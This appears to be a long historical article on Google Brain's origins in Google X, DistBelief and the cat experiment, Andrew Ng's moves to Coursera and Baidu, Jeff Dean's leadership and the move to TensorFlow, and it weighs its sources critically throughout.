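# Google Brain's move to Google Research and Andrew Ng's departure to Baidu, 2012–2016

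## How Google Brain began and why it left Google X, 2011 to 2012

Google Brain was Google's deep learning team from 2011 to 2023. It began inside Google X, the company's lab for risky long-term projects, and moved into the main research organisation, Google Research, in late 2012. It then grew under Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, from fewer than ten people to about a hundred by 2016. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who helped start it, left during its second year and became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014.

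The team worked on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number that is learned in training rather than set by hand. Training software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts every strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers call the learned numbers parameters. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units, so that later layers can respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier layers detect. For example, early layers might respond to edges, later ones to shapes formed by those edges, and still later ones to a face.

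Little of this was new in 2011. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a history of Brain for The New York Times Magazine, traces the idea to the 1940s and the method for training several layers to the 1970s and 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of that later work and eventually joined Google, told Lewis-Kraus that the field had lacked computing power and data, both of which Google had in large amounts.

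Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, created X in 2010, according to Mahajan (2025) in *Astro Teller on the X approach to innovation*. Teller, who runs the lab, says in Xconomy's *How the Google X Moonshot Idea Factory Works* that Google set it up for hard problems with no direct link to the core businesses. On X's podcast, in *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (2026), he recalls that the founders wanted a separate part of the company to find new problems rather than work on Google's current ones. X says a project "graduates" when it leaves the lab to join Google or become a company. Google Research, by contrast, was part of Google proper. Lewis-Kraus describes it as a loose division for forward-looking work, with roughly a thousand employees by early 2016.

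### A part-time start

In early 2011 Dean ran into Ng in a shared kitchen at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Ng was consulting for Google and had recently helped set up Project Marvin, an experiment with neural networks that X was funding. The name honoured the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, although he had co-written a book proving that one-layer networks could never solve certain very simple problems.

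Dean had worked on a primitive neural network as an undergraduate in 1990 and was interested enough to give the project his "20 percent", the share of working hours that Google expected employees to spend on projects outside their main job. He soon suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. Late that spring Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, arrived as the first intern. By then, Lewis-Kraus writes, some Google engineers were calling the project Google Brain.

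Some accounts name Dean and Ng as Google Brain's founders, while others name Ng and Corrado. According to Lewis-Kraus, Ng was there before the other two, and all three collaborated on the early work part-time. Ng's affiliation with Google remained loose. *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), which presented the team's results on Google's blog, lists him in its byline as visiting faculty.

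### DistBelief

The team wanted to train much bigger networks than anyone had trained before, but the usual hardware limited network size. Most deep learning researchers used GPUs, graphics processors that suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A GPU of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and lost most of its speed advantage when a network needed more, so researchers shrank their networks or their data to fit. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, instead spread a single network over large numbers of ordinary processors. Their software, DistBelief, divided the work in two ways at once.

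It split the network itself across machines. Each machine computed the outputs of some of the units and sent messages to other machines only where a connection ran between them. This works better when fewer connections cross between machines. A speech network with 42 million parameters, in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. Adding more machines slowed it down because the messages took more time than the extra processors saved. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters, whose units connected only to small patches of the layer below, ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines.

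DistBelief also ran several copies of the whole network, each on a different portion of the training data. Copies that learn from different data will drift apart unless something reconciles them. For that, Dean and colleagues used a parameter server, a shared store of the current value of every parameter. The store was itself spread over many machines; with ten of them, each would hold a tenth of the parameters. In the simplest version of the scheme, every copy repeats a short cycle:

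1. The copy fetches the latest parameters from the server.
2. It runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the gradient, which shows how the error on that batch would change with each parameter.
3. It sends the gradient to the server, which applies the update w′ = w − ηΔw. Here w is a parameter, Δw its gradient, and η the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the step.

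The copies do not wait for one another, so the others carry on if a machine stalls or fails, as some always will in a cluster of thousands. But each copy almost always works from slightly outdated parameters, because the others have since changed the server's values. Dean and colleagues conceded that there was little theoretical reason to think this was safe for deep networks, but it worked very well in practice. Two measures helped. They started training with a single copy before adding the others, and they used Adagrad, which gives each parameter its own learning rate and shrinks that rate as the parameter's past gradients add up.

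With this method they trained the speech network to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time that a GPU needed. The result doesn't show that the method used computing resources efficiently, because it compared a large cluster with a single GPU. The stated aim was the best accuracy in the least time "regardless of resource requirements", which was sensible for a company that already ran such clusters. A reviewer looking back in *Google DistBelief paper* (2017) judged that the approach's performance had long been surpassed and pointed out that, unlike its successor, TensorFlow, it could not spread training over many GPUs. The reviewer still thought the parameter server was a strong idea.

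### The cat paper

Brain became famous for an experiment that ran on DistBelief. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect something like a face from unlabelled pictures. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and scaled the images to 200 by 200 pixels.

The images had no labels to check the network's answers against, so the researchers trained it to compress each image into a more compact description and then rebuild the image from that description. The training software penalised differences between the rebuilt image and the original. It also penalised descriptions that relied on many groups of features at once, which pushed the network towards using a few informative ones. The network had nine layers and 1 billion parameters, while other large networks of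 the time had around 10 million. Each copy ran on 169 machines, and five copies trained together for three days on a cluster of 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

The researchers then tested whether any single unit in the trained network could detect cats. They ran a labelled set of cat faces and other pictures through the network and measured how well each unit's output separated the two. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly, a modest improvement over the 64.8% that answering "no cat" every time would have scored. The best detector of human faces scored 81.7%, against the same 64.8% baseline.

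In a network this large, some unit could look like a cat detector by luck, especially since the researchers used the test pictures themselves to pick the best one. To check for this, Le and colleagues ran the same search on the network before training, and its best unit reached only 66.0% accuracy. In another control, they removed the training frames in which standard software found a face, and the face detector's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about what much simpler methods achieved.

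So the team used labels only after training, to find out what the units had come to respond to. In *Brain*, its own history of the project, X wrongly says that the team fed the network "random thumbnails of images of cats" from the 10 million videos. The frames were random, regardless of content, and Dean and Ng wrote at the time that the network never received an image labeled "cat". The error matters because picking out cat pictures beforehand would have meant doing by hand the sorting that the experiment was supposed to do without.

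A less famous but probably more telling result in the paper came from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that people had sorted into categories. After the network had also learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels, the researchers trained it further with the labels. It then put 15.8% of pictures into the right one of about 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system and under 0.005% for random guessing. Dean and Ng announced this as a 70% relative improvement and credited the vast amounts of unlabelled data on the web.

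But Le and colleagues also trained the same network on the labelled pictures alone, and it reached 13.6%. On that comparison, about two thirds of the gain came without unlabelled data. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the network scored 19.2% with the unlabelled stage but only 16.1% without it, below the previous best of 16.7%. The unlabelled data clearly helped on both tasks, but the gain without it on the first, harder task was encouraging for Google, which had labelled data in bulk for some of its products, such as recordings of speech with correct transcripts.

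### Leaving X

Brain was still part of X when Le presented the cat paper at a conference in June 2012. In a blog post that week, *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee called the paper the work of "a Google X project". X dates Brain's graduation from X to late 2012, without giving a month. Lewis-Kraus places it after the team's first year or two, and adds that Brain then had "fewer than 10 people" and only a vague idea of where the work would lead. That count must leave out some collaborators or part-timers, since the DistBelief paper of the same year has twelve authors.

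X also writes that the team joined "Google AI", but Brain joined Google Research in 2012, and Google announced the name Google AI only in 2017. The online copy of Dean and Ng's June 2012 blog post has the same error, with a byline that gives Dean a title at Google AI.

X says the team left because it had proved the technology in the lab and decided it was ready to apply it across Google's products. X wrote this years later, when many of those products had already succeeded, so the explanation surely reflects some hindsight. But it fits what Teller has said about the lab's purpose. Brain's most obvious uses were for problems Google already had, like bad transcriptions and photos that nobody could search, while X existed to look for problems elsewhere. In Guizzo's late 2016 interview, *Astro Teller, Captain of Moonshots at X, on the Future of AI*, Teller says the best outcome for a maturing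 project is to become an independent company under Alphabet, Google's parent since 2015, whereas Brain "went back to Google".

Speech recognition was the clearest early example of what Brain could do there. A speech recogniser has to identify the basic sound at each moment in a recording. Dean and colleagues trained a network to do this using 1.1 billion examples. It took in eleven overlapping 25-millisecond slices of audio and sorted the middle one into one of several thousand categories of sound. According to Lewis-Kraus, when Brain's speech team replaced part of the old system with a neural network, quality improved more than anyone had seen in 20 years. He gives no error rates, and the judgement seems to come from people close to the work, so it is hard to say how large the gain was.

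The team was already working with other Google groups before it left X. In June 2012 Dean and Ng reported collaborations on speech and on modelling language. The move made this direction official and changed the standard for success. At X the team had to show that very large networks could do something remarkable, whereas inside Google the networks had to improve a product more than the engineers' existing system did. By November 2016 Fortune (2016) credited Brain with more than 1,000 deep learning projects, for products including YouTube, translation and photos.

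### Did Brain pay for X?

One claim about Brain's graduation from Google X has become exaggerated through retelling. In his account of the move, Lewis-Kraus mentions in passing that Teller said Brain had "paid for" everything the lab cost. Taken literally, this would mean that a group of fewer than ten people financed all the lab's projects, including the self-driving cars and internet balloons.

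The remark comes from an interview Teller gave Conor Dougherty of The New York Times in February 2015. A Spanish-language blog post, *Astro Teller y el ROI de Google X*, reproduces the exchange. Dougherty asked what responsibility X had to Google's bottom line. Teller replied that X owed Google new problems and new businesses, on a longer horizon than the rest of the company. Dougherty then asked whether any products had delivered that yet, and Teller said it would be fair to say Brain was producing value for Google "comparable to the total costs of Google X".

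A better speech recogniser is worth something to Google even if nobody pays for it, but estimates of its value depend on who makes them, and Teller gave no figure or method. It is also unclear whether "total costs" meant one year's budget or everything X had spent since 2010. If he meant the latter, the sum was large. Business Insider India's *CRITICS BE DAMNED* (2015) cited a Boston Globe report that Google had put billions into the lab. Teller also had an obvious interest in the answer, because he ran an expensive lab and was facing a question about profit.

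The timing is also off. Teller was speaking in 2015, in the present tense, about a team that had left X more than two years earlier and had been growing inside Google Research since. Lewis-Kraus put the remark in a passage about the team's departure, so a reader could easily conclude that Brain had covered X's costs by 2012, which Teller's words do not support.

An overstatement earlier than "paid for" appeared in February 2015, when Business Insider India ran Teller's exact words under a headline saying that Google's moonshots "do, in fact, make money". When Guizzo asked about financial pressure again in 2016, Teller suggested imagining a buyer for everything that had graduated from X. He said the price would be many times what the projects had cost to build, but he gave no figure.

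## Andrew Ng's two moves: from Google to Coursera, then to Baidu

Ng left Google Brain in 2012 to run Coursera, an online education company he had just founded with his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller. He joined Baidu two years later. Many accounts combine the two moves and describe Baidu as hiring him from Google in 2014.

### When Ng left Google

Ng's own dates are clear to the year. In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, he places his work on Brain "between 2011 and 2012" and says he was happy to hand the team to Dean because it already had "tremendous momentum". Ford remarks that Ng stayed at Google until 2012, and Ng did not correct this, though he had the chance to before publication. The San Jose Mercury News gives the same years in a career summary published with its interview with him, *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search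 giant Baidu* (2016). Lewis-Kraus also writes that Ng left in Brain's second year, just as Hinton arrived.

The month Ng left Google is uncertain, and he may have left gradually. Google's blog post on the cat paper still listed him as visiting faculty in June 2012, when Coursera was already offering courses. Wired's *Man Behind the 'Google Brain' Joins Chinese Search Giant Baidu* (2014) reports that from 2012 he split his time between running Coursera and doing AI research, but doesn't specify where he did the research. Some of it was at Stanford, where his group was building neural networks on GPUs. But a Wired profile from May 2013 still described him as working on Google Brain. Either he kept a loose connection to the project into 2013 or the profile was out of date.

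When Baidu announced Ng's appointment in May 2014, press reports differed on whether he was leaving Google. Sterling, in *Baidu Hires Andrew Ng, Google's Lead "Brain"*, wrote that Baidu had "stolen away the head" of Google's deep learning project. The South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google Brain head Andrew Ng to lead Baidu's artificial intelligence drive* correctly described his Google role as a former one. Baidu's press release also used the past tense for his time at Google. Ng's farewell to Coursera's users, *A personal message from Co-founder Andrew Ng*, discussed stepping back from daily work there and did not mention Google. Jue (2014), in *Baidu, Chinese Internet company, hires Stanford artificial intelligence professor Andrew Ng*, added that he was on leave from Stanford. Baidu therefore hired Ng from Coursera, and by then Dean had been leading Brain for well over a year.

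The "momentum" Ng credits to Brain came partly from how he had introduced it to the company. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Andrew Ng*, he recalls that many people at Google thought neural networks had already failed, so he began with the speech team, which was far from Google's most important or lucrative group. Success there helped him win over Google Maps, where the networks read house numbers in street photographs. He started serious talks with the advertising team only after that. He also told Ford that his first act as leader was to teach a deep learning class to around 100 Google engineers, many of whom became allies.

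Ng says he pitched the project to Larry Page based on one graph by Adam Coates, a student in his Stanford group. The graph showed performance rising with scale, though Ng has described its horizontal axis as the amount of data in one interview and the size of the model in another. Senior colleagues had warned him that pursuing scale instead of inventing new network designs was a bad career move.

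### How Baidu hired him

Kai Yu, an old friend of Ng's, had helped found Baidu's deep learning labs and thought Ng was in the wrong field. "He was doing amazing things in online education, but this is not AI," Yu told Wired. On a visit from Beijing in March, Yu suggested that Ng join Baidu, and the two talked over breakfast and dinner at a Palo Alto hotel. Yu introduced him to two Baidu vice presidents, and Ng later flew to Beijing for a three-hour lunch with the chief executive, Robin Li. Sterling places these meetings over the previous year, but Ng wrote in May that he had been reconsidering his interests "in recent weeks", so the recruitment probably took about two months.

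Ng gave two reasons for the move. The first was that Coursera no longer needed him every day. It had a new chief executive, Rick Levin, and EdSurge's *Coursera Co-founder Changes Course* (2014) put its users at nearly 7.7 million. The second was that he wanted to return to AI and liked the prospect of building an international research organisation "from scratch". He stayed on as Coursera's chairman.

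Baidu (2014) announced Ng's appointment on 16 May, at the opening of its research and development centre in Sunnyvale, California. Ng became chief scientist and head of Baidu Research, which had three labs: the new Silicon Valley AI Lab, the Beijing Deep Learning Lab and the Beijing Big Data Lab. Jing Wang, a senior vice president, said the purpose was to bring together Chinese, American and other researchers to advance Baidu's "technological leadership".

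The Silicon Valley lab started from scratch, but Baidu was already using deep learning. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), Baidu put neural networks into its voice search in November 2012, and recognition errors fell by a quarter. A similar change cut errors in reading printed text by almost a third. Another network chose which advertisements to show, and Li told investors that the technology had helped raise profits. Baidu also had a small office in Cupertino, California, whose 30 or so senior engineers and scientists were all Chinese, according to a former director. Baidu wanted Ng partly because he might attract people who would otherwise have gone to Google or Facebook.

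The press release gave no budget. Wired reported that Baidu would invest about $300 million over five years in the whole project, including the Beijing side. Three months later, MIT Technology Review said the money was for the new Silicon Valley lab and a development office on the same floor. The San Jose Mercury News, in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup*, also tied the sum to the California expansion, so it seems more likely that the money was for California alone. The figure was a plan, and none of these reports shows what Baidu actually spent.

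The hiring targets differ for a similar reason. Ng aimed to have 70 AI researchers and systems engineers in the lab by the end of 2015, while Wired and the Mercury News gave figures of about 200 for the Silicon Valley site. The larger number presumably included the development office. However, Wired wrote that most of the 200 would be deep learning researchers and systems engineers, which is hard to reconcile with a target of 70. At 200 people, $300 million over five years would be $300,000 per person per year, including computers and rent.

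### The bet on GPUs

DistBelief ran on ordinary processors. Ng told Ford that towards the end of his time at Google he came to think deep learning should move to GPUs, and that he pursued the idea at Stanford rather than at Google. Coates led the work there and followed him to Baidu to run the Silicon Valley lab.

Coates and colleagues got round the memory limit of a single GPU by dividing the neural network among many. GPUs compute so quickly that, on an ordinary computer network, they would spend much of their time waiting for one another's results, so the team linked its servers with InfiniBand, a fast connection common in supercomputers. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), whose title refers to off-the-shelf parts, they trained a network of 1 billion parameters on three machines in a couple of days. The cat network, which was about the same size, had taken three days on 1,000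 machines. With 16 machines, the Stanford system could train networks of more than 11 billion parameters, over six times as many as the largest network in the DistBelief paper.

MIT Technology Review put the cost of roughly matching Google's system at $20,000, a fiftieth of the price, which implies that Google's cost about $1 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which already owned its machines and could use them for other work afterwards. Still, a price of $20,000 made such a system affordable for university groups, very few of which could get a cluster of 1,000 machines.

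The work also had some influence on Hinton, whose students won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a network trained on GPUs. Hinton told Manufacturing Business Technology, in *AI Visionary Teaches Humans to Teach Computers*, that several people had suggested GPUs to him, but the work of Ng's team "was what convinced me". He must have meant earlier experiments at Stanford, because the $20,000 system came after the contest.

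At Baidu, GPUs would mainly make training faster. A new speech model could take a week or more to train, and Ng wanted to halve that time. The Beijing labs already used simpler GPU clusters, and the new lab hired Bryan Catanzaro, a researcher from the GPU maker Nvidia, to help build better ones.

### Deep Speech

The lab's stated quest in 2014 was software that could learn without labels. Ng had believed in this since about 2005, when Hinton sketched an argument for it on a napkin at a conference. Ng repeated the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast:

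1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. Suppose that each stores one bit of learned information.
2. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds.
3. To fill the connections in that time, a person must learn 10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵ bits per second.

No parent labels the world for a child at 100,000 bits per second, so most of what people know must come from unlabelled experience. Ng admits that this argument is crude. It assumes, for example, that experience has to set every connection. Even if the conclusion is right about people, engineers could not infer from it what would work best on the computers of 2014. Ng now calls the early emphasis on unlabelled data the thing "we really got wrong", and says they were right about scale.

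The lab's best-known product, the speech recogniser Deep Speech, learned from labelled data, in this case recordings with transcripts. Earlier recognisers passed a recording through a chain of separately built parts, such as a model of basic sounds and a pronunciation dictionary. In *Deep Speech* (2014), Hannun and colleagues trained one neural network to turn sound directly into letters, and used a separate model of word sequences to choose among likely spellings. They also mixed background noise into clean recordings, which gave the network many hours of noisy speech with known transcripts.

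The standard measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. On a widely used set of telephone conversations, Deep Speech had an error rate of 16.0%, better than earlier published results. On a noisy test that the researchers made, it scored 19.1%, while Google's system, the best of four commercial ones, scored 30.5%. The second result is impressive but should carry less weight, because the lab chose the test and had trained its system for noisy conditions.

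*Deep Speech 2* (2015), by Amodei and colleagues, applied nearly the same method to English and Mandarin, using almost 12,000 hours of transcribed English. The team reported that better use of GPUs made training seven times faster than in its previous system, so experiments took days instead of weeks. Ng had wanted to halve the training time. On clear audiobook recordings, the system's error rate was 5.3%, compared with 5.8% for paid human transcribers. On real recordings from noisy places, it was 21.8%, compared with 11.8% for people. On 100 short Mandarin queries, the system got 3.7% of characters wrong, slightly fewer than a committee of five native speakers.

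In *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, Ng said speech recognition still wasn't reliable enough to use all the time. He was also proud of a less glamorous project, an internal platform that let any Baidu engineer apply deep learning. Some engineers had used it to predict a day in advance that a hard disk would fail.

### The ImageNet breach

Baidu's image researchers got into trouble in 2015. That May, a team led by the scientist Ren Wu reported an error rate of 4.58% on the ImageNet contest's test, slightly lower than Google's 4.82%. The test counts an error when the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses.

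The organisers keep the correct answers secret and let each team check its results on their server only twice a week. In June they announced that Baidu's team had used several accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. The limit is there because teams can learn a little about the hidden answers from each score. A team that tries 200 variants and keeps the best will pick one that happens to suit the test pictures, even if it is no better on new ones. Baidu's lead was only 0.24 percentage points, so this kind of selection could easily account for it.

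The organisers barred the team from submitting for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed Wu. The breach hurt Baidu Research, which Ng had joined to make Baidu a leader in the field, even though Wu's team was not part of the Silicon Valley lab that built Deep Speech.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Three years later he told Ford that Mars might well be crowded and polluted one day, with children dying there, and that he would like to prevent that. But he found it hard to do anything productive about the problem because "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". He also doubted that a superintelligent system could appear suddenly, and thought people who expected this were extrapolating too simply from trends.

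Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

Russell's reply that life support has to be ready before the trip counters the claim that the problem is too distant to matter. It is a weaker response to Ng's other claim, that nobody yet knows how to work on the problem productively. Whether that is true depends on whether researchers can find useful things to do, and in 2016 members of Ng's old team at Google helped publish a list of problems they thought were ready for study. Ng's case also depends heavily on timing, because the comparison with Mars is weaker the sooner human-level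 AI arrives. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected humanity to build it eventually but could not say whether it would take 100, 500 or 5,000 years.

In the same conversation he called talk of aligning such systems with human values a "huge distraction" from bias, inequality and the malicious use of faked video. He also said that a company whose product is doing harm would much rather promise a regulator not to wipe out humanity than discuss a repair that might cost it revenue. This suspicion about companies' motives has since become central to his position. In September 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he regards the warnings as a wave of PR meant to shape regulation, and that he had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. But even if some companies benefit from the warnings, that doesn't settle whether the danger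 is real, and Russell's argument does not depend on who gains from it.

### Leaving Baidu

Ng announced his resignation in March 2017 and left the following month. Axios' *AI expert Andrew Ng steps down from China's Baidu* (2017) reported that Baidu had hired Qi Lu, a former head of search at Microsoft, as company president two months before the announcement. Axios offered no evidence of a conflict between the two men, and Ng has not described one, so the timing alone does not show that Lu's arrival pushed Ng out.

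By then he was leading a group of about 1,300 people, a figure Lewis-Kraus gave in December 2016 and Ng's website repeats. The biography in Ford gives "several thousand", which is probably too high. Neither number is comparable with the 2014 targets, which covered only Silicon Valley.

Ng told Ford that the Baidu team was "running very well" after three years, so he decided to move on. Another reason he gave was that he had enjoyed starting new businesses at Baidu, including its self-driving car and smart speaker teams, more than supporting the existing ones. He then founded AI Fund, which builds start-ups, and Landing AI, which helps established companies outside the internet industry use AI. He told Fortune (2018) that Google and Baidu were great companies but that there was a lot one could do outside them.

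He had explained his earlier exits in much the same way, saying that Brain had momentum when he left it and that online education was "healthy and growing" when he stepped back from Coursera. This may all be true, but people seldom announce that they are leaving a team in poor shape, and only Ng has given a detailed account of why he left any of the three.

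## Jeff Dean's leadership and the growth of the team, 2013 to 2016

Dean at first spent a fifth of his working time on Brain, and he was running it by the time it had settled into Google Research. Google does not seem to have announced the change, and Ng's account of handing over the team gives only the year, 2012. As late as December 2016, Lewis-Kraus called Dean the "de facto head" of Brain and gave his title as senior fellow, which is an engineering rank rather than a post. Lewis-Kraus also confirmed a story told as a joke at Google, that the company had promoted Dean to Level 11 in a system that stopped at 10.

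Dean's standing at Google probably helped Brain more than a higher title would have. He had joined the company in 1999 as roughly its 25th employee and had worked on the core software underlying nearly all its major projects. The executives therefore had good reason to listen when he told them that the company needed new hardware.

It is less clear whom Dean reported to. *Meet Google's artificial intelligence chief* (Rao, October 2015) introduced John Giannandrea as Google's head of machine learning. Giannandrea also took charge of search in early 2016, according to *Google appoints new AI chief in reshuffle at the top* (PCR, 2018). He is the most likely candidate, but neither article says Dean worked under him.

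Descriptions of Brain's place in the company also vary. TensorFlow's project page, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain* quotes, put the team in a "Machine Intelligence research organization". Dean's biography on the publisher O'Reilly's website put it in Google's Research Group. *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017) described Brain as one of several teams within Google Research whose researchers set their own agendas. Machine Intelligence was probably a division of Google Research, in which case all three descriptions are correct.

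### Hinton and the new recruits

Geoffrey Hinton arrived in 2012, as Ng was leaving. He wanted to spend only three months away from the University of Toronto, and for contractual reasons Google had to hire him as an intern. At the orientation Hinton, who was in his sixties, had to ask what an LDAP (a user login) was. The other interns wondered who he was until one of them recognised him in the lunch queue.

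A few months later Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest. Their network had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, according to a table in the conference tutorial slides *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks* (Dean and Vinyals, 2015). In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, the company the three had started. Hinton told Lewis-Kraus he had assumed Google was after their intellectual property. "Turns out they were interested in us," he said. He continued to spend half his time in Toronto.

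Brain had fewer than ten people when it left X and about a hundred in 2016, but there seem to be no published headcounts for the years between. Author lists give a rough idea of its growth. The 2012 DistBelief paper had 12 authors, and the November 2015 white paper on its successor, *TensorFlow* by Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), had 40. Some of the 40 may not have belonged to Brain, and some of Brain's members surely didn't work on TensorFlow.

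The team outgrew several offices. For a while it shared a floor with Google's executives, until an administrator asked its members to stop letting people sleep on the couch outside Larry Page and Sergey Brin's suite. It then moved across the street. When Lewis-Kraus began visiting in June 2016, there were rows of empty desks, most with a note giving a new arrival's name and starting date. All the desks were occupied by the time he published his article in December.

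Some of the newcomers came for only a year through the Brain Residency, a programme Dean announced in October 2015 for people who wanted to learn to do machine learning research. The first 27 residents started in mid-2016 and wrote more than 40 papers that leading conferences accepted. A second group of 36 followed in July 2017, by which time Brain was also taking more than 50 interns a year. Lewis-Kraus doesn't say whether his figure of a hundred included residents, but if it did, they made up more than a quarter of the team.

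Training its own researchers made sense for Brain, because hiring established ones had become very expensive. Lewis-Kraus describes seven-figure starting salaries as "not unheard-of", and Mark Zuckerberg was personally courting graduate students for Facebook. Brain also lost researchers. Tomas Mikolov, who had worked closely with Quoc Le on networks for language, went to Facebook. The TensorFlow white paper still listed Sutskever as an author in November 2015, but the next month he co-founded OpenAI, a new research lab.

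### Brain and DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that also did deep learning research, but did not put it under Dean or merge it with Brain. Four years later, Healthcare Innovation's *Google veteran Jeff Dean takes over as company’s AI chief* still described them as separate research organisations. The figure of about a hundred people therefore leaves out much of Google's AI research.

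In *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future* (Vanian, 2016), Dean discusses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward. He says its main use in Google's core operations came from DeepMind, which worked with data-centre staff to control the cooling. The program had about 18 settings to adjust and a clear measure of success, which was lower power use at safe temperatures. It found combinations that the staff thought odd but that worked well. Dean considers search results a much harder case, because there are far more possible actions and it isn't obvious whether a user liked a result.

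Google Brain and DeepMind stayed separate until April 2023, when Google combined them under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in AI.

### How widely Google used deep learning

Several counts from 2015 and 2016 show deep learning spreading through Google, but they measure different things. Rao wrote in October 2015 that more than 100 teams were working with the machine learning group, up from a handful a year earlier. Two weeks later, the TensorFlow white paper reported that more than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies had deployed neural networks using DistBelief. The second number is probably lower because it leaves out teams that were still experimenting. The group Rao described also seems to have been Giannandrea's whole organisation, not just Brain.

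In November 2016, Fortune credited Brain with 1,000 deep learning projects, which is the most impressive number but also the hardest to interpret. Dean and Vinyals showed a chart of deep learning's growth at Google that counted project directories containing a file that describes a model. The figure of 1,000 looks like the same kind of count. If so, it includes experiments that never reached a product and work by many other teams, so saying that Brain's researchers "created" them all gives Brain too much credit.

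Still, all the counts show growth, and more users meant more demand for software and computing power. Rao also reports that machine learning code used more computing power than anything else on Google's systems in 2015, but gives no figure.

### From DistBelief to TensorFlow

DistBelief could train large networks of standard kinds, but researchers found it hard to try new ideas on it. The parameter server was the main obstacle. With the basic training method, the server only has to subtract the gradient times the learning rate from each parameter: w′ = w − ηΔw. A common refinement called Momentum also keeps a "velocity" v for each parameter, which builds up over many steps. In its usual form, the rule is

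v′ = μv + Δw, then w′ = w − ηv′,

where μ, a number below 1, sets how much of the old velocity carries over. Parameters whose gradients keep pointing the same way then move faster, while gradients that flip back and forth partly cancel.

The change is two lines of algebra, but making it on DistBelief meant rewriting the server's C++ code to store a second number for every parameter and run extra steps at each update (Abadi, Barham et al., *TensorFlow*, 2016). Most of the researchers worked in simpler languages such as Python and could not do this themselves.

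TensorFlow removed the special server. A researcher writes a short program that describes the whole calculation as a dataflow graph, a network of operations connected by arrows. Each operation does one thing, such as multiplying or adding, and the arrows carry arrays of numbers, called tensors, between operations. A layer of a neural network becomes a multiplication by the connection strengths, an addition and a simple function applied to the result. The parameters are stored in variables, which are operations that keep their values between runs.

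TensorFlow then works backwards through the graph from the error to each parameter and adds the operations that compute the gradients. The update rule is also part of the graph, so Momentum needs only another variable for the velocity and a few more arithmetic operations. Researchers could write these in Python without changing the underlying system.

The graph also made it easier to change hardware. Each operation can have several versions, for example one for ordinary processors and another for GPUs. TensorFlow assigns every operation to a device, and where an arrow connects two devices, it inserts a pair of operations to send and receive the data. In principle, the same program could train on a cluster of GPUs, serve users from Google's own chips and run on a phone. Google had previously maintained separate systems for large-scale training and small-scale use.

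GPUs had become important by then. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had needed only two of them, for six days, to train their contest winner.

Using hundreds of GPUs instead of thousands of ordinary machines made it more practical for the copies of a network to wait for one another during training, which DistBelief's copies did not do. Abadi and colleagues describe keeping slow machines from holding up the rest by running a few spare copies and using whichever results arrive first at each step. This raised the training rate by up to 15%. Dean and Vinyals report that an image network trained with 50 copies working in step took 19.6 hours to reach a level that ten copies took 80.3 hours to reach, so five times as many copies made training 4.1 times as fast.

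Dean and Vinyals wrote that such speed matters because researchers can tolerate experiments that take one to four days, but only the most valuable experiments are worth one to four weeks. They advised "Don't even try" for anything longer than a month.

Google open-sourced TensorFlow on 9 November 2015. The announcement for researchers, *TensorFlow* by Dean and Monga (2015), says DistBelief was so closely tied to Google's internal systems that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. A post for the general public, Google's *TensorFlow*, says the release would let people exchange ideas through working code as well as papers. Google also stood to gain recruits who already knew its tools, although neither post mentions this.

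The first release of TensorFlow ran only on a single machine. DistBelief had been built to spread training across many machines, and Google promised to add that ability to TensorFlow later.

The two posts also give different figures for speed. Dean and Monga say TensorFlow was twice as fast as DistBelief on some benchmarks, while the figure in the public post is up to five times as fast. TensorFlow at first compared badly with other software. In an outside test on one GPU, a training step for a standard image network took 326 milliseconds in TensorFlow and 96 in Torch, a rival, partly because TensorFlow used an older version of Nvidia's software library. By the time of the 2016 paper, both took 81 milliseconds, and more than 60 teams at Google had used TensorFlow.

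### Three minutes of speech a day

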